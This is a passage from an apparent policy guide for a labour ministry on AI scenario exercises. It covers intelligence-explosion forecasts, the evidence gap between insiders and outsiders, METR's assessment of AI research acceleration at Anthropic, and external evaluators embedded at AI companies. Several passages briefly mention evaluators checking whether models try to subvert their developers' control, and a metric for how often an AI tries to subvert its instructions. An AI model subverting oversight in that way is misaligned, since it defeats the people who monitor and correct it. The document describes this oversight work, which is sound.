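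The formula assumes that people's share of the work stays the same and that the remaining work can't be done alongside the rest. In the explosion model, the human share shrinks towards zero, which removes the limit. In the **expanding pie** model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If the 19-week project needs 15 more weeks of such work, it takes 34 weeks and runs only 2.9 times as fast as before. Progress may still be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

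Despite these differences, participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one. The workshop also found that frontier AI companies already use their best models for research, often before releasing them, and that each new generation does more of the work. Participants thought better indicators would be very valuable, although many of these depend on information that only the companies have. They disagreed about how likely an explosion is, and the report doesn't include a count of how many held each view.

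They also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some thought an AI system that can do AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, there would be a delay between the automation of AI companies and large effects elsewhere. This delay may matter more to the ministry than the speed of research. It would probably be shorter for programmers than for most workers, because programming is central to AI research.

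### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not reveal in advance which camp is right, because each can explain why contrary evidence is temporary. At the time of the workshop, AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the fast camp could see the start of an acceleration. The slow camp could reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so AI will just run into the hard ones sooner.

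Neither reply is unreasonable, and a simple calculation shows why people who give them continue to disagree. Suppose a participant gives acceleration a 70 per cent chance. She thinks AI systems had a 50 per cent chance of struggling with a mouse if acceleration is coming, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. If she learns that they do struggle, her estimate should fall only to 66 per cent (0.35 / 0.53). If she had thought the chances were 20 and 80 per cent, it would fall to 37 per cent. Organisers should therefore ask for these two numbers before anyone knows the result, because afterwards people can easily decide that they expected it all along.

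Some evidence would fit one model much better than another. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, that favours the expanding pie. If the list of human tasks shrinks every year and no new ones replace them, that favours the explosion or the fizzle, and the time between generations would help distinguish the two. However, all four models allow for modest gains at first, so the evidence may come late. The ministry's report should state this possible delay as a finding, since an official who reads only that "experts disagree" may assume that another year of data will resolve the matter.

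### Four sources of agreement

A theme that everyone supports can still be worth little. Twenty members of the ministry's panel might all accept each of the following statements for very different reasons.

| Statement | Source of the agreement | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry should be able to open a retraining course within six months | **Shared conclusion**: people reach it from different scenarios | Ask each person for their reasons and see whether these differ |
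| Firms will still need senior programmers in 2035 | **Shared assumption**: every scenario depends on it, but nobody has argued for it | Ask someone to write a scenario in which it is false |
| The length of the tasks AI can finish is the best measure of progress | **Product of the briefing**: the baseline used this measure | Ask the question before people read the baseline, or give half of them a different one |
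| The government should support workers through the transition | **Vague wording**: everyone imagines a different policy | Ask what each person would fund, and what they would cut to pay for it |

Only the retraining course is ready to go into the minister's two pages. The assumption about senior programmers may be true, but it belongs in a list of assumptions that would upset the plan if false.

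The findings of the CSET workshop also vary in how well they are supported. Several sources support the shared conclusion that companies already use AI for research. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, and companies' own publications describe heavy use. The evidence that this makes research much faster is weaker, since programmers can believe they are working faster when they are slower.

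The agreement that an explosion is possible and that preparation is needed is partly due to vague wording. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance and someone who gives it 60 per cent can both call it possible. "Preparation" could mean an emergency plan or strict limits on the companies, and the discussions did not settle on strong recommendations. The call for better indicators is probably sound, but the organisers had made indicators one of the workshop's main topics, so participants were likely to find them important.

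Workshop participants have the most trouble noticing assumptions they all share, and comparing their scenarios with another exercise's can help. In all four of CSET's models, companies use more and more AI in their research, and none of the models includes a serious accident that makes companies or governments hold back. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, by contrast, a major incident in 2028 sharply slows the growth of computing power used for training.

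Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews used terms such as "intelligence explosion" in fairly similar ways, but this may be because the interviewers defined each key term when it first came up. The team tried to avoid leading people, for instance by defining research-automating AI more broadly than earlier work had. Recruitment can also make participants' views look more alike. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the team had found seven participants by searching for papers on that subject.

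### Why five reports may not be five witnesses

Many of the same people and measurements appear in several exercises, so when these exercises reach the same conclusion, they don't each provide separate support for it.

| Person or organisation | Involvement |
|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Co-wrote *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* and the CSET report |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Co-wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, commented on CFG's scenarios |
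| Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty | Wrote the OECD study with colleagues, contributed to CFG's scenarios |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota | Reported on the Ottawa workshop, commented on CFG's scenarios |
| Jonas Sandbrink, UK AI Security Institute | Advised the OECD, took part in the CSET workshop |
| METR | Supplied measurements or tests used by the OECD, CSET and CFG |
| Epoch AI | Supplied data used by the OECD and CFG |

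The UK AI Security Institute also worked with GO-Science on the UK Government's 2026 scenarios. CFG based its upper limits on computing power partly on *AI 2027*, and met regularly with other scenario writers in a group that Convergence Analysis had founded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on the OECD study, but Hobbs and colleagues had received input from that report's writers, so citing each in support of the other is circular.

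The field is small, and it is reasonable for scenario writers to consult the people who know most. But the resulting overlap makes agreement between exercises weaker evidence, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much weaker. If the errors of *n* exercises have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent exercises. Five exercises with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the real correlation between AI scenario exercises, so these figures are only illustrative.

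Tracing each shared finding back to its origin is more practical. If the OECD and CSET both report that the tasks AI systems can complete are getting longer, and both cite METR, the ministry has only one measurement. The finding that AI will take over coding and other engineering work first has better support. All eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to drive research automation over the following five years. In Field and colleagues' interviews a year later, 17 of 25 participants described a path that starts with programming. The two teams asked different questions and probably interviewed mostly different people, though anonymity makes this impossible to check. But Field and colleagues had read Owen's study, and both groups came from a community in which researchers read the same papers. The ministry could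 count the two studies as somewhat more than one source but less than two.

Overlap may increase because the UK Government wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across departments. This will make departments' plans easier to compare, but if the health and defence ministries both conclude that AI adoption follows capability, they may agree only because they used the same scenarios. At least one department should occasionally start from a different baseline.

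### An agreement between opponents

Agreement is more informative when it comes from people who usually disagree. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. People often treat it as the opposite of *AI 2027*, which appeared the same month. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

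The statement grew out of the CSET workshop, so the two are not independent evidence of agreement. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they could not. This is good evidence of real agreement, because they were looking for disagreement. The published statement is weaker evidence, because Carlini wrote a first draft and the others edited it until everyone was satisfied, which favours wording both sides can accept.

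The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Until then, they think people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Both think that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human values, and that current systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure on their own. They also want governments with enough expertise to follow the industry, independent audits and more transparency from developers.

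This agreement is partly a matter of definition. If strong AGI matches the best people at almost everything, its arrival in the next decade could hardly be normal. Both sides also think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon, while the *AI 2027* side agrees "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The agreement would survive a small change in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but not in Kokotajlo's.

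Both sides also considered it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Rapid progress on benchmarks, such as the saturation of FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, therefore does little to show which side is right. The two sides disagree about what such scores mean. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close research automation is. Narayanan and Kapoor think such benchmarks measure real work poorly, and expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 more years.

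The main open question is whether obstacles outside the laboratory will continue to limit AI. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that building strong AGI would itself require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that the two sides name different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, treats self-improving AI as a central question, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think better technical design can't remove the external obstacles.

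They add that a new breakthrough in capability shouldn't make people more sceptical of their view, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This makes the view hard to test with the evidence the other side finds most persuasive. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and they would regard strong AGI within a decade as a failure of their framework.

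There is no obvious compromise either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing two worldviews can produce an inconsistent one, and that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A ministry that planned for a midpoint between the two might prepare for a future that neither side considers likely. It would do better to keep both accounts and first fund measures that are useful in either, such as a faster way to open courses. For the next few years, it can also rely on the shared expectation that displaced workers will probably find other tasks. But the statement doesn't cover what those tasks will pay or whether firms will give them to people without experience, so it offers little reassurance about junior programmers.

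The opponents also promised to work together on measures that would show which future is approaching. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related project called CRUX, which gives AI systems long, messy tasks in the real world and examines a small number of attempts closely. Kapoor and colleagues report that in the first experiment, an AI agent built an app and published it in Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan, as well as Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped to organise the CSET workshop, but none of the *AI 2027* authors. CRUX tests the practical abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks miss. It could settle disagreements between the two sides only if the *AI 2027* authors also stated in advance which results would change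 their minds.

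## Unequal access to frontier systems and internal data

Both sides of the *AI 2027* debate can examine what an AI agent does when it publishes an app, but not how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic or OpenAI, because the companies keep most of that evidence private. An exercise about AI research automation therefore brings together **insiders**, who have access to a developer's unreleased systems and internal data, and **outsiders**, who don't. An engineer from an AI company might tell the labour ministry's panel that AI systems will finish month-long software projects by next summer, and add that she isn't allowed to say why. The ministry has to decide how far to believe her and how to record what she said.

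### Four kinds of access

An insider can have one kind of access without the others, and each kind can mislead.

| Kind of access | What it can show | How it can mislead | Who may have only this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of unreleased models | Whether a new system can do work that released ones can't | People remember striking successes and pick tasks that suit the system | An outside tester |
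| Internal measurements | How fast test scores and output are rising | Tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check | An evaluator who studies the company's data |
| Knowledge of plans and computing power | When the next system is due and how large it will be | Plans slip | An investor or a supplier of data centres |
| Daily experience of the work | Which tasks researchers have handed over and where they still lose time | One team may not be typical of the company | A former employee |

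METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an unusual mixture of access. For 11 weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The team probably saw better measurements than most Anthropic engineers do, but had far less experience of the daily work.

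The ministry can ask each participant which kinds of access they have, at which company, and until when. An engineer at one company is an outsider at all the others, and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date.

Even a very well-informed engineer can answer only part of the ministry's question. Suppose the panel thinks AI systems have a 50 per cent chance of finishing month-long projects by 2028 and, if they do, a 40 per cent chance that insurers cover unchecked code and large firms then stop hiring juniors. The chance of the whole sequence is 20 per cent. If the engineer persuades everyone that the projects are 90 per cent likely, the combined chance rises to 36 per cent. She may be right about the projects, but she knows no more about insurers than the others do.

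### The interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of insiders' and outsiders' views on AI research automation. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven had written papers on the subject, and eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. The team asked early participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or who disagreed with them.

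Seven of the 25 people worked at frontier AI companies and four were former employees of such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits.

The researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements. All of them had thought about such scenarios, and they reported discussing them regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. The academics' views varied more. More of them expected fundamental obstacles that only new ideas could remove, and several had given the subject little thought. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe.

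The groups' views also overlapped. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. Two of these fifteen thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Only two of all 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

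Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 transcripts, was that a public release would help competitors. In ten transcripts, participants mentioned limited computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants also gave reasons why companies might not keep systems internal. In ten transcripts they mentioned that companies need revenue to satisfy investors, and in seven that governments might intervene. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full system for itself.

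If the 17 are right, outsiders will know less and less about the systems that matter most for fast scenarios.

Five of the nine academics in the study were doctoral students, whereas everyone from the frontier companies was a research scientist, so some of the divide may reflect seniority. Claude sorted the answers for the charts, and the example prompt gave it each participant's type of organisation along with the transcript. If the prompts for the other charts did the same, Claude may have classified some ambiguous answers as sceptical partly because they came from academics. Sorting the answers again without the affiliations would be an easy check.

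### Why insiders and outsiders disagree

Participants offered four explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had better **information** because they had seen how quickly the systems improved and how often sceptical arguments turned out to be wrong. Some also mentioned **self-selection**, since firm believers tend to leave universities for AI companies. Sceptics pointed to **financial interest**, because companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Others described differences in **culture**. Academics said that their colleagues reward criticism and that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being thought a crackpot. At AI companies, leaders bring the subject up themselves.

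The four former employees might have helped to separate these explanations, since they no longer had access but still remembered what they had seen. But their views were mixed, and four people are too few to learn much from.

METR's work at Anthropic a year later is a better test of the information explanation. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the CSET report, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's staff changed their minds without becoming Anthropic employees, which suggests that information explains at least part of the divide. They may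 also have absorbed some of the company's outlook during 11 weeks of close contact.

The result doesn't refute the academics' doubts about original ideas, which are compatible with AI giving better assistance. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that it made few fully autonomous contributions.

Financial interest is harder to assess because it can work in both directions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. It also had a reason to make its progress look slow, because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had already crossed. Its public report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain.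 Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public claim sounded lower than the private evidence supported, so outsiders can't correct for financial interest just by lowering every company's figure.

Self-selection and culture are easier to check in a workshop. The ministry can ask each insider when they first expected rapid progress and what they had seen by then. Someone who expected it before joining a company wasn't persuaded by internal data, although they may still be right. The ministry can also ask academics when they first doubted rapid progress and what they had seen by then.

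### How the same starting point leads to 56 or 34 per cent

Insiders and outsiders can disagree even if they start from the same estimate and nobody is biased. Suppose both give acceleration a 30 per cent chance. The insider then sees an internal result that is three times as likely if acceleration is coming as if it isn't. To update, she multiplies her odds by three:

0.30 / 0.70 × 3 = 1.29, and 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 56 per cent.

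The outsider hears only that the insider has seen something impressive. He thinks people at AI companies say this 90 per cent of the time if acceleration is coming, and 75 per cent of the time if it isn't. The claim is therefore only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely if acceleration is coming. His odds of acceleration rise from 0.43 to 0.51, which raises his estimate of its probability from 30 to 34 per cent.

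| What the participant learns | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 30% |
| An insider's claim | 1.2 | 34% |
| An independent evaluator's conclusion | 2 | 46% |
| The evidence itself | 3 | 56% |

The evaluator's ratio is based on assuming that she would reach this conclusion 80 per cent of the time if acceleration is coming and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. All these figures are illustrative, but using figures gives the panel something specific to argue about. The moderator can ask the outsider how often he thinks an engineer would make the same claim if progress were about to slow, rather than whether he trusts the engineer.

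Discussion alone will not close the 22-point gap between the insider's 56 per cent and the outsider's 34 per cent. She would have to show him the evidence, or he would have to find a reason to trust her more. If he adopts her figure without either, he is treating her claim as though it were the evidence.

Consulting more insiders may not help much because, like overlapping scenario exercises, they may draw on the same evidence. If five engineers make the same claim, an outsider who treats their reports as independent arrives at an estimate of 52 per cent. But if all five saw the same internal result, the estimate should stay close to 34 per cent.

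People also differ in how much they trust such claims. Mowshowitz says METR's report changed his views only slightly, because he had already believed similar warnings from people inside the companies. Readers who had discounted those warnings had more reason to be surprised.

### What outsiders could and couldn't see in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had three new models that the public couldn't use. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup in progress of about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding these models. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate had not otherwise changed.

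Other companies also have internal systems that outsiders can't examine. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

METR's figure of 1.9 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on ordinary work. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

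Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Amdahl's law suggests how both figures could be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be about 1.9 times as fast.

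METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for similar reasons. In a May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

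Companies also publish automation figures that can't be compared with one another. Alphabet says that AI generates half of Google's new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Anthropic's staff report how many times more productive AI makes them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. Even if AI writes a large share of the code, research may speed up only slightly. If programming takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI does half of the programming instantly, they finish their work only about 11 per cent faster. Before the ministry uses a company's figure in its baseline, it should record what the figure counts, who supplied it and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

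### Claims that nobody else can check

METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic removed the information because it was commercially sensitive and because revealing what caused the speedup could help other companies go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

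The argument about risk is plausible, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed evidence would help a competitor. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where its reasoning depends on something hidden. METR had access to the hidden evidence, but says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

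A workshop can avoid part of this problem by excluding proprietary information, as Lifland and Griffin's did. Outsiders then don't have to sign non-disclosure agreements, everyone can question the same evidence, and the organisers can publish the reasoning in full. The participants are still unequal, however, because an engineer who knows about an unreleased model will be influenced by it when she makes an estimate. If she writes 56 per cent and gives only public reasons, critics may question those reasons at length without learning that the unreleased model affected her answer.

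The rule can also keep public information out of the discussion. Suppose an outsider guesses that a certain training method explains recent progress, and the engineer knows he is right. She may avoid discussing the method, including published papers on it, so as not to confirm the guess. Participants may then draw conclusions from her silence, especially if she has talked freely about everything else.

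Employees have good reason to be careful. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, engineers who read about the case may say less at the next workshop. The ministry should agree on the rules with each participant's employer beforehand and never press anyone to explain an estimate.

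A ministry can ask insiders for two estimates, one based on public evidence alone and one on everything they know. If an engineer writes 35 and 56, her private information accounts for about 21 points. People find it hard to ignore what they know, so her first estimate will probably be somewhat too high. The difference can also reveal some of an insider's private information, so the ministry could collect the answers anonymously and publish only the medians for a group of at least five insiders from several companies.

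### Separating the results, and testing what data change

The simplest remedy is to report results by level of access. Suppose the panel has five insiders with a median estimate of 55 per cent and 15 outsiders with a median of 30 per cent. The median of all 20 would probably be close to the outsiders' figure, and readers wouldn't know that the people with the most information disagreed. With separate medians, the minister can see the gap and ask about it. Field and colleagues group answers by affiliation in their charts. Affiliation is only a rough guide to access, so the ministry should also group answers by the four kinds of access in the table, as long as each published group is large enough to protect its members.

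Separate results for insiders and outsiders show a gap but not its cause. To find the cause, the ministry can ask a company to show the outsiders some internal data, and record their estimates before and after. If the outsiders move from 34 to 50 per cent, information accounts for 16 of the 22 points between them and the insiders. If they stay at 34, the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the data, or about something else.

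Such a test needs a comparison group, which the adversarial collaboration on AI risk lacked. Half of the outsiders could see the internal data while the other half spends the same time discussing public evidence. A company can persuade almost anyone by selecting five impressive results from 50, so the outsiders should first list the measurements they want and then note which ones the company provided.

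METR's experience at Anthropic resembles such a test, though it was not planned as one. The evidence of what its team expected comes from Mowshowitz's later account. Dated forecasts, written by each team member before the first day at the company, would have taken almost no effort and shown much more clearly how the internal data changed their expectations.

### Standard indicators

Few governments could send a team into a company for 11 weeks, so regularly reported figures would be more useful to most ministries. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and its effects. Companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power among uses, and how much of their research budget goes to capital such as computing power. Recording how researchers spend their time, or how often an AI system tries to subvert its instructions,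 would take more work.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because no single one is reliable. For example, if a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing power, AI may be taking over research work, or chips may have become more expensive. The first explanation becomes more likely if researchers also spend less of their time on experiments and more on checking AI's work.

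They also suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. This would protect companies' secrets only if enough of them took part. If two companies report and the government publishes the average, each can work out the other's figure. If four report, a company that spends 40 per cent of its computing power on automated research and sees an average of 25 per cent learns only that the other three average 20 per cent.

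In January 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that the available data depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI didn't focus on research automation. More data was available by the end of November, but the companies still chose what to publish. Anthropic included speedup estimates in reports on new models, using its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and McCandlish promised a fuller analysis within weeks of METR's report. OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both kinds of data are useful, but the ministry can't combine them into one trend.

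### Evaluators inside the companies

An **embedded evaluator** works inside a company for a time and publishes what they find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Embedded evaluators are also useful for scenario exercises because, at least in principle, they can see what insiders see without depending on the company for their income.

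Access has grown quickly. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

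| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, by six people with access roughly like that of the company's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months, six people, on whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
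| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, by contrast, needs the company's approval to publish.

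In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the company's arrangements are more limited than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

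The publication rules cover claims that insiders can't support. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". A ministry could use the same rule for its panel. The panel would then report which conclusions depend on evidence that a company declined to confirm, without revealing the evidence.

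Evaluators' independence is still a weak point. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But it pays Accenture for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a company should evaluate it. The companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator that expects to be invited back may soften a conclusion without being asked, so outsiders should give its statements less weight than those of a fully independent evaluator.

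A more basic problem for the ministry is that even complete reports from OpenAI's pilots may contain little about how fast AI research is going, because the pilots examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company's safeguards work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027. McCandlish says that METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic began earlier and is separate from the embedded programme. At the end of November 2026, that study was the main outside check on the speed of research inside any frontier company, and it covered only Anthropic.

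The ministry could use what evaluators know without waiting for more reports. It could give two of its 20 places to people who have worked as embedded evaluators, report their estimates separately from those of the other two groups, and ask them which published figures they would no longer rely on after seeing the internal ones. They may not be free to give reasons, but a list of figures to avoid would still improve the baseline.

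## Using the scenarios and checking them against events

The labour ministry now has revised scenarios and a record of who doubts which step, but it still has to decide how many programmers to train. According to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, scenario planning methods all evaluate a strategy across several plausible futures. The ministry can do this with a table of scores. It then needs a way to tell which future is arriving and, eventually, how good its scenarios were.

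### Three policies in four scenarios

Suppose the ministry uses the four scenarios from its two-axis table to compare three policies. It can add training places, cut places now and spend the money on retraining, or keep the present number and prepare a retraining course that could open within six months. Officials score how well programmers would fare under each policy, from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented.

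| Policy | Juniors use AI as a tool | Firms cut juniors, then find faults | Juniors become checkers | Junior hiring collapses | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand places | 80 | 60 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrain now | 40 | 45 | 35 | 50 | **35** |
| Prepare a course | 70 | 65 | 70 | 30 | 30 |

A cautious minister might use the **worst-case rule** and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. That policy is retraining now, which never scores below 35. But its lowest score is only five points higher than that of preparing a course, and retraining now has a serious drawback if juniors become checkers. Firms will then want thousands of new programmers, and the ministry will have closed the courses that could have trained them.

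**Regret** measures this kind of loss as the difference between a policy's score in a scenario and the best score any of the policies achieves there.

| Policy | Juniors use AI as a tool | Firms cut juniors, then find faults | Juniors become checkers | Junior hiring collapses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand places | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Retrain now | 40 | 20 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
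| Prepare a course | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

A minister who wants to minimize regret would prepare a course. It is the best policy in only one scenario, but in the others it is never more than 20 points behind the best one.

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an official adds a guaranteed public job for every displaced programmer, which scores 90 if hiring collapses and 20 in the other scenarios. The best score in the collapse scenario rises from 50 to 90, so the largest regret for preparing a course rises from 20 to 60. Retraining, whose largest regret is still 55, becomes the choice, even though the existing scores haven't changed and the public jobs have the highest largest regret, at 70. The ministry should therefore settle its list of policies before anyone fills in the table.

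Neither rule uses probabilities, so a panel that can't agree on them can still apply both. But rough estimates show how much the disagreement matters. If the three milder scenarios are equally likely, expansion has the highest average score when the chance of a collapse is below about 29 per cent. Preparing a course is best between 29 and 59 per cent, and retraining now is best above that. Panellists who put the chance at 10 per cent should therefore favour expansion, and those who put it at 60 per cent should favour retraining, though only by a fraction of a point.

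This calculation works only if the scenarios exclude one another. The UK Government's scenarios don't, because the real future could contain elements of all five.

### Writing the future in which the policy works

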